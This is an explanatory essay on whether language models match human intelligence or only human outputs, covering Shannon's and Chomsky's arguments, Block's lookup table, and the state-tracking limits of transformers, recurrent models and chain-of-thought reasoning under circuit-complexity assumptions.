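# Whether Language Models Approximate Human Intelligence or Only Human Outputs

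## The question and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, most of it by people, and adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. These programs can hold conversations, write software and solve mathematical problems, but people disagree about what this success shows. A program that predicts human writing well enough may have to acquire something like the thinking that went into it, or it may learn only to reproduce the kind of text people write.

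When a language model succeeds at a task, a common reply is that it performed well but only by imitation. Gilestro (2026) objects in *The Mimicry Trap* that critics who argue this way often cannot say what evidence would change their minds. The complaint is fair, but the difficulty is partly that the word "approximate" covers claims that need quite different evidence.

### Three kinds of match

A child and a calculator asked for 36 + 59 will both answer 95. The child adds 6 and 9, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, 2025) describes this digit-by-digit, right-to-left routine as the conventional method. A calculator built around a binary adder stores 36 as 100100 and 59 as 111011, passes the bits through logic gates to get 1011111, and converts that to 95 for the display.

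The two have an *output match*, since they produce the same text. They have an *ability match* on this task, since both succeed at it. They lack a *process match*, since they compute the answer in different ways.

A longer page of sums also separates the first two. Suppose the child forgets a carry and writes 85 where the calculator prints 95. The calculator's ability is now greater than the child's, but its output no longer matches, because a faithful imitation of this child would include the 85. If the same sum is written as a story about marbles, the calculator cannot accept it as input.

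Whether two processes match also depends on how finely we describe them. Described coarsely, the child and the adder both work column by column and carry. Described more finely, the child remembers that 6 and 9 make 15, while the adder's gates have no stored sums to look up. Language models seem to add in yet another way. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a helix, which they appear to manipulate to reach the sum.

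### How a language model works

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are usually words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. Most models today are *transformers*. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) describes a transformer in its simplest form as a function that takes in a text and outputs one token. The transformer turns each token of the text into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives each position a weighted average of the lists at other positions, and a small network then transforms each position separately. The transformer processes all positions in parallel.

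After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run through the layers is called a *forward pass*. To write a paragraph, the program repeatedly picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model's context is the stretch of text it can take in at one time.

*Pretraining* is the stage in which the model learns to predict the next token. If the model gave the token that came next a probability p, it receives a penalty of −log p. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half gives a penalty of 1 bit, and a probability of one in a thousand gives about 10 bits. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to lower the average penalty. Pretraining is a form of *imitation learning*, in which a system learns to reproduce the recorded behaviour of a teacher. The penalty depends on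 the text alone, so in principle a model could capture the regularities of a body of writing without capturing how any of its authors thought. A model that has had only this training is a *base model*.

After pretraining, developers usually use *reinforcement learning*. The model makes attempts and receives scores, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. If a mathematics problem is scored only on the final answer, resembling a human solution doesn't raise the score. So pretraining rewards matching human outputs and this sort of reinforcement learning rewards ability, but neither directly rewards working as people do. This is why it matters which system a claim is about. Gilestro makes his strongest claims of intelligence for models embedded in systems with tools, memory and feedback, and very few for base models.

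### State machines

A *state machine*, or finite automaton, is a device that has finitely many states and moves between them as it reads each symbol. The parity machine, about the smallest useful example, reads a string of 0s and 1s and determines whether the number of 1s is even or odd. It has two states, Even and Odd, and starts in Even. A 1 flips the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged.

Given the string 1011, the machine starts in Even, and the first 1 moves it to Odd. The 0 leaves it in Odd. The next 1 moves it back to Even, and the last 1 moves it to Odd, which is correct because the string contains three 1s.

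Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave the general form of such devices. Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), used two functions:

output = f(input, state)

next state = g(input, state)

For the parity machine, g is the flipping rule. The machine retains only its state, so after a million symbols it has no record of how many 1s there were or where they appeared, and it doesn't need one. Working out a system's state after a sequence of updates is called *state tracking*. Parity is a standard example of a function that some simplified transformers provably cannot compute, even though tracking it looks trivial here.

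### Shannon's approximations and Chomsky's reply

Shannon's paper also contains a precursor of the language model. He treated a source of text as a process that emits one symbol after another, each with a probability that depends on the symbols before it. Miller and Chomsky, in *Finitary Models of Language Users* (1963), trace this idea to the mathematician A. A. Markov, who in 1913 sorted 20,000 successive letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* into vowels and consonants and counted the patterns in overlapping groups of three. Shannon built a series of such processes for English, using 26 letters and a space, and printed a sample from each.

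| What the choice of the next symbol takes into account | How the sample begins |
|---|---|
| Nothing (all 27 symbols equally likely) | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ |
| How common each letter is | OCRO HLI RGWR NMIELWIS |
| The letter before | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE T INCTORE |
| The two letters before | IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT FROURE |
| How common each word is | REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD APT |
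| The word before | THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER |

Shannon produced most of these samples with a book. For the last one, he opened the book at random and wrote down a word, then opened it somewhere else, read until he found that word, and wrote down the word after it. He then repeated the search with the new word. The samples stayed coherent over roughly twice as many letters or words as the method took into account. Shannon concluded that a sufficiently complex process of this kind could represent a source satisfactorily. He stopped there because the next step would have taken an enormous amount of labour.

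The linguist Noam Chomsky thought that extending the series would never produce a grammar of English. In *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), he considered a machine that has one state for every sequence of n English words and chooses the next word by how often it follows that sequence. He granted that the output would look more and more like English as n grew, because longer stretches would come directly from the sample. But a grammar has to separate a language's sentences from non-sentences, and he saw no general relation between that distinction and frequency.

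In *Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky (1957) gave the example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is nonsensical but grammatical. The same words in reverse order are both nonsensical and ungrammatical. He assumed that no part of either string had ever occurred in English discourse, and inferred that any statistical model would rule out both for the same reason.

That inference fails because a statistical model need not give zero probability to whatever it has not seen. Pereira (2000), in *Formal Grammar and Information Theory*, tested the example with a very simple model that predicted each word from the previous one through 16 hidden classes, which it had learned from newspaper text. The model made the grammatical string about 200,000 times as probable as its reversal. One pair of sentences does not show that the model learned a grammar, and Pereira did not suggest that it did, but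 the result refutes the claim that a statistical model cannot distinguish the two. The model distinguished them by using an internal variable, the hidden class, that appears nowhere in the text.

Chomsky's other argument, which has lasted better, is about memory. In the sentence "If either the man who said that the bridge is closed is arriving today or the train is late, then we should wait," a reader who sees "if" has to remember that a "then" is due. After "either", they also have to remember that an "or" is due before the "then", and after "the man", that a singular verb is due before the "or". English lets a speaker put one such construction inside another. Each pending item is one of at least two possibilities, so m pending items have at least 2^m combinations, and a finite-state device needs a separate state for each. Twenty levels of nesting require at least 1,048,576 states. Chomsky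 concluded that "English is not a finite state language," because no finite number of states is enough if nesting has no limit.

The argument depends on that "if". Chomsky pointed out that English becomes finite-state if there is an upper limit on nesting or sentence length, because one could then list the sentences, and a list is a trivial finite-state grammar. He regarded any such limit as arbitrary. Still, every text anyone has read or written is finite, and people lose track of nested clauses long before the twentieth level. Kornai goes further in *The Counterrevolutionary*, an essay written around Chomsky's ninetieth birthday, and blames most of Chomsky's early arguments on misunderstandings about supposedly infinite sequences.

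The impossibility therefore doesn't apply to finite texts, but Chomsky's argument about economy still does. He said that the list would be too complex to be of much use, and that linguists assume infinitely many sentences because this simplifies their descriptions. For example, a device that keeps a stack of pending words and always settles the newest one first can handle twenty levels of nesting with twenty slots of memory, while a plain set of states needs more than a million states to do the same.

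### Why being a finite-state machine settles nothing

Language models are finite-state machines. Chomsky's theorem says that English is not a finite-state language, so one might conclude that the models cannot have mastered English. If a model has a context of at most n tokens, only finitely many texts fit in it, and each can count as a state. When a new token arrives, the oldest drops out and the model moves to another state. This is Chomsky's machine with one state per word sequence, except that the model computes its probabilities, whereas Shannon counted them. Some designs carry a running memory forward instead of rereading the text, but that memory can also take only finitely many values if its numbers are stored to a fixed precision. Real transformers meet both conditions because, as Lin and Barcelo note, they run on hardware with fixed precision and fixed memory.

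But a laptop is a finite-state machine by the same reasoning, and arguably so is a brain. Kornai recalls that the leading mathematical model of the brain in the 1950s was equivalent to a finite automaton. That model was crude, and a brain's voltages and chemical concentrations vary continuously, so the point is open to dispute. However, the philosopher Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that rounding off every stimulus finely enough would not change what a person thinks or does, and that human memories are finite anyway. If he is right, "it is only a finite-state machine" applies to the person who wrote a text as much as to the model that imitates it.

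The label also covers machines that differ greatly. Any process that uses only a fixed window of the last n symbols can be rewritten as a finite-state machine, but the reverse is not true, as Chomsky showed with a three-state machine. Parity is a simpler example. A two-state machine can track whether the number of 1s so far is even, but the last n symbols are not enough to determine this once the start of the string has dropped out of the window.

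### Block's lookup table

Block mainly wanted to refute the definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. This definition descends from Alan Turing's test of whether a judge can tell a machine from a person by conversation. Under it, a complete match of ability, over everything someone might say to the machine, would be enough for intelligence.

Block asks the reader to imagine a large and clever team that writes down every conversation two parties could type in an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. The team might decide to answer as somebody's Aunt Bertha would. The list is finite because only finitely many strings can be typed in an hour. A simple machine stores the list. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one, and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator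 replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, and it continues this way for the rest of the hour.

Block describes a machine that replies sensibly to whatever the interrogator tries, but he writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster." If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

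Block rules out one kind of process but does not require the human kind. He imagines Martians who talk, trade and write journal articles as people do but whose minds work on different principles, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. So on his account, a difference between a model's processes and a person's is no reason to call the model unintelligent.

Not everyone accepts even the narrow conclusion. *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Another response amends the definition so that intelligence means responding sensibly without exponential growth in search. Block seems right to answer that this amendment concedes his point, since it is already a condition on the inner process.

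The amendment does identify the peculiar feature of Block's machine, though, which is its size. He roughly estimates 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences an hour, which gives 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine need only be logically possible, which is enough to refute a definition but not to judge an actual language model. For a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, the equivalent table needs an entry for each of 50,000^1,000 texts, or about 10^4699. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up only 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so it cannot be storing a separate answer for every text.

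This is why the phrase "just a look-up table" misleads. Grunewald (2023), in *Against LLM Reductionism*, grants that models are look-up tables in the sense that they map inputs to outputs, but denies that this means they only memorize. The parity machine's behaviour could also be written out as a table. Covering all strings of up to 1,000 symbols would take about 2 × 10^301 rows, while the machine itself has four transition rules. The table and the rules give the same results for all those strings, but only the rules also work for a string of 1,001 symbols.

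A machine can be compact and still lack intelligence. Block suggests that a much smaller device might do as well as most people in a conversation test if it combined some stored exchanges with a bag of tricks. He has in mind Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by looking for words such as "father" and returning a stock question about them. A language model's parameters might likewise hold memorised passages and shallow tricks, or they might hold general rules, something closer to a simulation of the person writing, or a mixture that varies by subject. It is an open question which of these a given model has learned, and its developers cannot look up the answer in a design document. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), the AI company Anthropic explains that its models learn their own strategies during training, and that these "arrive inscrutable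 to us, the model's developers."

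## Which state machines a transformer can compute

A language model can learn only rules that a transformer can carry out, and transformers are poorly suited to running state machines. The parity machine takes one step per symbol, and each step depends on the result of the one before, so a string of a thousand symbols takes a thousand steps. A transformer passes every text through the same fixed number of layers, around a hundred in the largest models with published designs. If it used one layer for each step, it would run out of layers early in the string. To track parity over long strings, it must compute the answer some other way.

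### Shortcuts

A transformer can find the parity of a string by counting. For the string 1011, an attention operation that gives all four positions equal weight computes the average of 1, 0, 1 and 1, which is 3/4. Multiplying by the length gives three 1s. Dividing 3 by 2 leaves a remainder of 1, so the answer is Odd. A longer string can have a larger count but needs no more layers.

This is an ability match without a process match. The transformer gives the same answer as the machine, but nothing inside it switches between Even and Odd.

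The same method works for any counter that wraps around. Imagine a dial with positions 0 to 4 that starts at 0 and turns by 3, 1, 3, 4 and 3 places. Step by step, it points to 3, 4, 2, 1 and 4. A transformer can instead count how often each size of turn occurs. Three 3s, one 1 and one 4 add up to 14, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that eight layers of an idealised transformer are enough for a dial with any prime number of positions and a text of any length.

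Counting works here because the turns give the same total in any order. In many machines the order matters. Liu, Ash, Goel and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that these machines have a shortcut too, though a slower one. It treats each symbol as a rule that gives the next state for each current state. Two rules in a row amount to a single rule, so neighbouring rules can merge in pairs, and the results can merge again, until one rule remains. For 1011, the rules are flip, stay, flip, flip. The first pair merges into flip and the second into stay, and those two merge into flip, which takes the starting state Even to Odd.

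Merging four symbols took two rounds. A thousand symbols take ten rounds and a million take twenty, because each round halves the number of rules. A transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the text's length can therefore simulate any finite automaton. Even if each round took three layers, a hundred layers would allow 33 rounds, enough for more than eight billion symbols. The limits described below therefore concern texts of unlimited length and do not show that a deep transformer must fail on texts of the length people give it.

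However, merging needs more layers as the text gets longer. To work at every length, a transformer needs a shortcut of constant depth, such as counting.

### Breaking a machine into parts

Some machines have such a shortcut and others probably don't. The distinction comes from a theorem that the mathematicians Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965. It states that a cascade of simple parts can simulate any finite-state machine. Each part of a cascade reads the input and the states of the parts before it.

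Each part is either a flip-flop or what algebraists call a simple group. A flip-flop is a memory that holds the last value written to it. A simple group is a device in which every input rearranges the states reversibly and which cannot be broken into smaller parts. The most familiar examples are dials with a prime number of positions, such as the parity machine, which has two. Decomposing a machine this way is like factorising a whole number into primes, except that a machine may have more than one decomposition.

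A small cascade can read the symbols "on", "off" and 1, and track whether the number of 1s that arrived while it was on is even or odd. It consists of a flip-flop that stores on or off, followed by a two-position dial that moves at each 1 if the flip-flop is on. Suppose the input is on, 1, 1, off, 1, on, 1. One block of transformer layers can work out, at every position in parallel, whether the latest switch was "on" or "off". The next block counts the 1s at the "on" positions and gets three, so the answer is odd.

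A flip-flop has a constant-depth shortcut because a single attention operation can find the most recent write and ignore everything before it. Prime dials also have a shortcut, which works by counting. A transformer can stack these shortcuts, using one block of layers for each part, so the number of blocks depends on the machine and not on the length of the text. Machines that can be built from flip-flops and prime dials alone are called soluble, and Liu and colleagues proved that constant depth is enough for all of them. Their construction allowed a different transformer for each input length, while *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* gives a construction that uses the same parameters for every length.

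### Four levels of state tracking

The same decomposition ranks state machines in difficulty by the hardest kind of part each one needs. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* distinguishes four levels and matches each to something a programmer does with variables.

| Level | Line of code | What fixes the current state | Algebraic name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write once | let x = 4 | Whether the write has happened | r-trivial |
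| Overwrite | x = 2, after an earlier x = 4 | The most recent write | aperiodic |
| Self-increment | x = x + 5 | The sum of the increments, as a remainder | soluble |
| Swap | (x, y) = (y, x) | In general, every swap and its order | general finite |

Each level includes the ones above it. Increments wrap around at some maximum, because a finite machine cannot count forever.

Repeating an overwrite, such as setting x to 2, changes nothing, while repeating an increment, such as adding 5, changes x every time. In an aperiodic machine, repeating any input eventually stops changing the state. A reader tracking x can forget all its earlier values after an overwrite, but a mistake about any single increment makes the total wrong.

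The paper uses this sensitivity to estimate how often real programs involve the harder levels. It takes short Python functions from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, and counts the steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final output. Many functions have very low or very high sensitivity, and fewer fall in between. The paper takes this as a sign that the harder kinds of tracking matter for ordinary code. This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because a function that contains no dial and only joins pieces of text together is also sensitive to every step.

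### Why the hard case needs five cups

Swapping is like the game in which someone hides a ball under one of several cups and moves the cups around. With three cups in positions 0, 1 and 2 and the ball at 0, swapping positions 0 and 1 and then 1 and 2 moves the ball to 2. Making the same swaps in the opposite order moves it to 1. The ball's final position therefore depends on the order of the swaps and can't be worked out just from how often each one occurred.

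There is still a shortcut for three cups. Swapping positions i and j moves a ball at position p to i + j − p, with 3 added or subtracted as needed to give a position from 0 to 2. This also works for the cup that stays put. For example, swapping 0 and 1 sends position 2 to −1, which is 2 again. The ball's position after a whole game is therefore i + j for the last swap, minus i + j for the swap before, plus i + j for the one before that, and so on, alternating signs back to the starting position. In the first game above, the sums are 1 and 3, so the ball ends at 3 − 1 + 0 = 2. In the second, they are 3 and 1, so it ends at 1 − 3 + 0 = −2, which is position 1.

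A transformer can do all of this in parallel. One block of layers determines each number's sign, which is a parity problem, and another adds the signed numbers and takes the remainder. The three-cup game is therefore a cascade of a two-position dial and a three-position dial, and it belongs to the self-increment level even though its instructions are swaps. Repeatedly swapping only two variables is just a parity problem.

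The four-cup game can also be broken into simpler parts. There are three ways to divide four cups into two pairs, and every swap of cups rearranges these pairings as if they were three cups. A transformer can first solve this three-cup game, which leaves four possible arrangements of the four cups. Two more two-position dials then determine which is correct.

This stops working with five cups. Of the 120 possible rearrangements, 60 take an even number of swaps and 60 take an odd number, so one dial can track parity separately. The 60 even rearrangements form the smallest simple group that is not a dial, and no cascade of flip-flops and dials can reproduce it. Tracking five or more cups through arbitrary swaps is therefore the standard example of the hardest level. Researchers call the five-cup case the S5 word problem, after the algebraic name for the rearrangements of five things.

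### Which designs reach which level

Which machines on the scale a model can compute depends on how it combines information across the text and how precisely it stores numbers. The table lists the results that *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* proves or takes from earlier work.

| Design | Precision of its numbers | State tracking it can express at every length |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, softmax attention | Fixed | Write once |
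| Transformer, softmax attention | Fixed, except inside the attention average | Some overwriting, not all |
| Transformer, softmax attention | Grows with the logarithm of the length | At most self-increment*; exact level unknown |
| Transformer, averaging hard attention | Grows with the logarithm of the length | Exactly self-increment* |
| Gated DeltaNet, no sign changes | Fixed | All overwriting, some self-increment |
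| Gated DeltaNet, sign changes allowed | Fixed | All four levels |

*If the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 differ.

Precision matters because attention produces averages. If a text contains a single 1 among a thousand symbols, the average is 0.001, and a model that stores numbers in steps of 1/256 rounds this to zero. Distinguishing 500 ones from 501 takes about 10 bits in a text of a thousand symbols and about 20 bits in a text of a million, so theorists often let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the text's length. Lin and Barcelo point out that real chips use a fixed number of bits, but an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to almost 17 million. The assumption is therefore reasonable at present context lengths, at least for the parts of a calculation that use 32 bits.

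Exactly where the weakest designs belong in the table also depends on the assumed arithmetic. The top row holds for some ways of rounding and adding, but a fixed-precision transformer that uses ordinary floating-point addition from left to right can also do some overwriting.

Real transformers turn attention scores into weights using softmax, which gives every position some weight. If one position's score is 10 higher than each of the others, it gets about 22,000 times as much weight as any one of them, but in a text with more than about 22,000 other positions, their combined weight is greater. This dilution helps explain why softmax attention has trouble finding the latest write in an arbitrarily long text. Averaging hard attention is an idealisation that avoids the problem by dividing all the weight equally among the top-scoring positions. The cleanest theorem about transformers, which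 places them exactly at the soluble level, applies to those with this idealised attention.

Recurrent models work differently. They read tokens in order and carry a memory forward, so they take a step per token just as a state machine does. Gated DeltaNet, a recent design of this kind, keeps a grid of numbers S and updates it at each token t by the rule

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

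Here k picks out a direction in the memory, which acts as a slot, and v is the new content. The number β sets how strongly to write, α lets old memories fade, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged. When β is 1, the update overwrites the slot's contents with v.

In general, the update multiplies the slot's old content by 1 − β, a multiplier mathematicians call an eigenvalue. If β stays between 0 and 1, the update can shrink the old content but never reverse its sign. If the designer lets β go up to 2, the eigenvalue can reach −1, and the model can track parity by flipping a number's sign at every 1 in the input. The same setting can swap cups. If k is the first slot's direction minus the second's, scaled to length one, an update with β = 2 and no new content exchanges the contents of the two slots. One token then performs one swap, whether there are two cups or five.

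Grazzi and colleagues proved in 2025 that, assuming exact arithmetic, a recurrent model of this type cannot track parity without negative eigenvalues. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* gives a Gated DeltaNet that tracks parity without them, using rounding errors to produce the alternation. So limited precision, which weakens a transformer, can sometimes give a recurrent model an ability it would otherwise lack.

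Several recent models are hybrids that mix attention layers with recurrent ones. When the recurrent layers allow sign changes, they can already run every finite machine, so attention cannot add any state tracking. It may still help with other things, such as retrieving a detail from far back in the text. Without sign changes, it is not known whether a hybrid reaches the whole self-increment level, though it would if it could take remainders.

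### The unproved assumption

No one has proved outright that a transformer cannot track five cups at every length. The argument that it cannot is based on comparing transformers with circuits, which are loop-free networks of simple logic gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys these comparisons.

TC0 is the class of problems that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Gates may take any number of inputs, but the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length n, for example as n² or n³. A forward pass with logarithmic precision stays inside TC0, because the number of layers is fixed and a small constant-depth circuit can compute each layer. These circuits need majority gates to compute attention's averages. With fixed precision, they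 don't need majority gates, and such circuits without majority gates provably cannot compute parity at every input length.

NC1 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose gates take at most two inputs and whose depth grows with the logarithm of n. The tournament of merging rules is a circuit of this kind, so every problem a finite automaton can solve is in NC1. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) includes a computer-checked version for parity, a balanced tree that combines the bits two at a time. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, and most theorists expect that NC1 contains problems outside TC0.

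David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking five shuffled cups is as hard as any problem in NC1. His proof uses shuffles to do logic. Suppose P and Q are two shuffles, and x and y are each true or false. The procedure does P if x is true, does Q if y is true, then undoes P if x is true and undoes Q if y is true. If either x or y is false, the cups return to their original order. If both are true, they usually end up in a different order. For example, with three cups in a row, if P swaps the first two and Q swaps the last two, the order goes from ABC to BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB. The cups end up in a new order only when x and y are both true, so the shuffle has computed "x and y".

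To compute a longer formula, one nests the trick, using the leftover shuffles as the new A and B. With three cups, nothing is left over after two levels of nesting, and with four cups, nothing is left after three. With five cups, the leftovers never run out. A constant-depth circuit that could track five cups could therefore evaluate every formula in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. The impossibility result is that, if the two classes differ, no transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision can track five cups through arbitrarily long games.

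AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but apparently not whether NC1 contains problems beyond TC0. A proof that it does would give a superpolynomial lower bound for TC0 circuits of every constant depth, meaning that some problem needs more than polynomially many gates at that depth. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026), from November, still describes such a bound for circuits just two layers deep as a major open problem.

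That proof would cover circuits chosen separately for each input length, but a single procedure generates all the circuits that describe a transformer, which makes it easier to prove that they can't compute something. Even so, Kolaitis and Sengupta reported in August that it was unknown whether TC0 circuits generated this way can solve every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. Separating TC0 from NC1 would have answered that question too.

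Theorists also have trouble proving limits on much weaker circuits, in which the majority gates are replaced with gates that test whether the number of 1s in their input is divisible by 6. *Topology inside NC1* (2026) notes that nobody has ruled out that such circuits, at constant depth, could solve every problem solvable in exponential time.

In November, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question. Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. In December, he wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that there was no good approach to P versus NP. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was much more hopeful after an OpenAI system proved a lower bound for matrix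 multiplication, a kind of result he had expected to be nearly as hard to prove as P ≠ NP. Their disagreement is about an obstacle that also applies to whether TC0 equals NC1, which is how to prove that no circuit within given limits can solve a problem. Neither answer to P versus NP would decide whether TC0 equals NC1.

The same autumn also gave a reason not to treat the assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ as a fact. Since 1999 researchers had derived many hardness results from the exponential-time hypothesis, which says roughly that a standard logic puzzle takes exponential time to solve. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reported that an OpenAI proof refuted the hypothesis in October. If TC0 and NC1 were equal, the known barrier to tracking five cups would disappear. Ordinary transformers might still be unable to do it, because the theorem that lets transformers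 compute everything in TC0 allows the lists of numbers inside them to grow with the text.

### What written steps add

A transformer can get past the barrier more easily with a *chain of thought*, in which it writes intermediate tokens and reads them back before it answers. Each new token takes another forward pass, which can use the results of earlier passes. If a model has 100 layers and writes 1,000 tokens, its answer can depend on a chain of up to 100,000 layers, each using the output of the one before. The length of the longest such chain is the computation's *serial depth*. Without intermediate tokens, the serial depth is 100, however long the question is.

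Five cups show the difference. Start with the arrangement ABCDE and swap positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 5, then 2 and 4, then 4 and 5. A model can write the arrangement after each swap:

CBADE, CBDAE, EBDAC, EADBC, EADCB.

For each line, the model has to find the last arrangement it wrote, find the next swap in the question, and look up the result. There are 120 arrangements and 10 possible swaps, so the lookup table has 1,200 entries. These steps don't require more layers for a longer game. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed-depth pass can solve the whole problem at every length, but writing one arrangement per swap breaks it into a series of easy problems.

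This is also closer to how a person would follow the cups, but only in the written lines, because the model may still use any shortcut its layers can compute to produce each line.

When a model picks one of 50,000 tokens, that token carries less than 16 bits from the top layer of one pass to the bottom layer of the next. The arrangement of five cups fits in one token, because seven bits are enough for its 120 possibilities. A problem whose state is too large for one token needs several tokens per step.

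How much the written steps help depends on how their number grows with the input length n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out the main cases in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, and Kolaitis and Sengupta collect them with later results. The results below assume logarithmic precision, and those for linear and polynomial numbers of steps also assume averaging hard attention.

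A model that writes only a logarithmic number of steps stays inside TC0, because such a short chain has few possible forms. With two possible tokens at each step, a 20-step chain has about a million forms, roughly the number of tokens in an input that would call for 20 steps. A constant-depth circuit can test all of these chains at once, discard every chain containing a token the model would not have written, and read the answer off the one that remains. Writing 20 steps on a million-token text might well help a real model, but in this theory it doesn't let the model compute anything that such a circuit couldn't.

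With a linear number of steps, a transformer can run any finite automaton, as with the cups, and compute anything a simple computer can compute in linear time. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that any problem a transformer can decide in linearly many steps takes an ordinary computer at most roughly quadratic time. With a polynomial number of steps, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on steps, it can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so it can run any program.

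The proofs of these stronger results use the written text as memory. A Turing machine has a tape of symbols and a head that moves along it one place at a time, reading and rewriting. The transformer writes down each move and each symbol the head leaves behind, rather than storing the tape itself. To find what the head is reading now, it adds up all the moves to get the current position, looks back for the last time the head was there, and copies the symbol written then. Attention does both the adding and the looking back well. A chain-of-thought transformer with no limit on its text is therefore not confined to finite-state machines, though any real one is, because its memory is finite, like a laptop's.

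These theorems establish that some number of steps is enough. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang, Rofin and colleagues, 2025) examines how many steps are necessary under unique hard attention, where each attention operation attends to only one position. To compute parity, such a transformer needs to write a number of steps proportional to the length of the string. Intuitively, a model that writes too few steps misses some of the bits, and changing one of those bits changes the right answer but not the model's.

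Yet the averaging transformer described earlier computes parity in eight layers without writing any intermediate steps. The results differ only because they assume different kinds of attention, and real softmax attention falls between the two idealisations. Unlike unique hard attention, it can average over the whole text, but only with limited precision. Neither theorem alone is enough to predict how many steps a particular language model needs.

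The design of the layers also affects how much a model has to write. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves that standard transformers need more written working than a hybrid does on a particular task. This may be because the hybrid's recurrent layers can carry forward a state that a transformer would have to write down. However, the hybrid in the proof also uses a modified form of attention, which could account for some of the saving.

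### From what is possible to what is learned

A proof that a transformer can run some machine gives one setting of its parameters that works. Training has to find such a setting through many small adjustments, guided by examples of limited length, and many other settings may fit those examples nearly as well. For instance, a transformer that counts with slightly too little precision makes errors only on long strings.

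Trained models can do worse or better than theory suggests. When *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* trained small transformers on sequences of up to 256 assignments that included swaps, they did not fully master even those lengths, although eight rounds of merging would have been enough for the longest sequences. Recurrent models without sign changes learned the self-increment sequences perfectly and stayed accurate at much greater lengths than those used in training, where the earlier theory of exact arithmetic suggested they would fail.

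## Which state machines training actually produces

A transformer trained on strings of up to 50 symbols can score perfectly on new strings of the same lengths without having learned a rule that works at every length. For example, it may have learned to merge neighbouring symbols for six rounds, which covers at most 64 symbols, or to count just precisely enough to tell 25 ones from 26. To check for such limits, researchers test for *length generalization*, the ability to stay correct on strings longer than those in training.

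A model that passes has a procedure that works at least up to the longest string tested, but that procedure can still be a shortcut such as counting.

Performance within the training lengths can also show whether a model has learned one rule or a separate trick for each length. If it has learned one rule, training on ten-symbol strings should help with twenty-symbol strings. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, found that models which share more knowledge between their training lengths also generalize better to lengths outside them.

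### A counting language that predicts where transformers extend

C-RASP is a small programming language that theorists use to describe what transformers learn to do on inputs of every length. At each position in a text, a C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet some condition, add and subtract such counts, and check whether the total reaches a fixed number. For example, "the number of a's minus the number of b's is at least 1" checks whether there are more a's than b's. The result of a check can serve as a condition for further counting.

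The language has no instruction for taking a remainder or for finding the most recent symbol of a given kind, so it can't express parity or a flip-flop. It therefore covers much less than transformers can express in principle.

Huang and colleagues had proved, under idealised assumptions about training, that transformers generalize to longer inputs on every task expressible in C-RASP, but nobody had a general way to check which finite-state machines C-RASP covers. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient test. A machine passes exactly when it can be built as a cascade of counters that move up and down between fixed limits, like a count of open brackets with a maximum depth.

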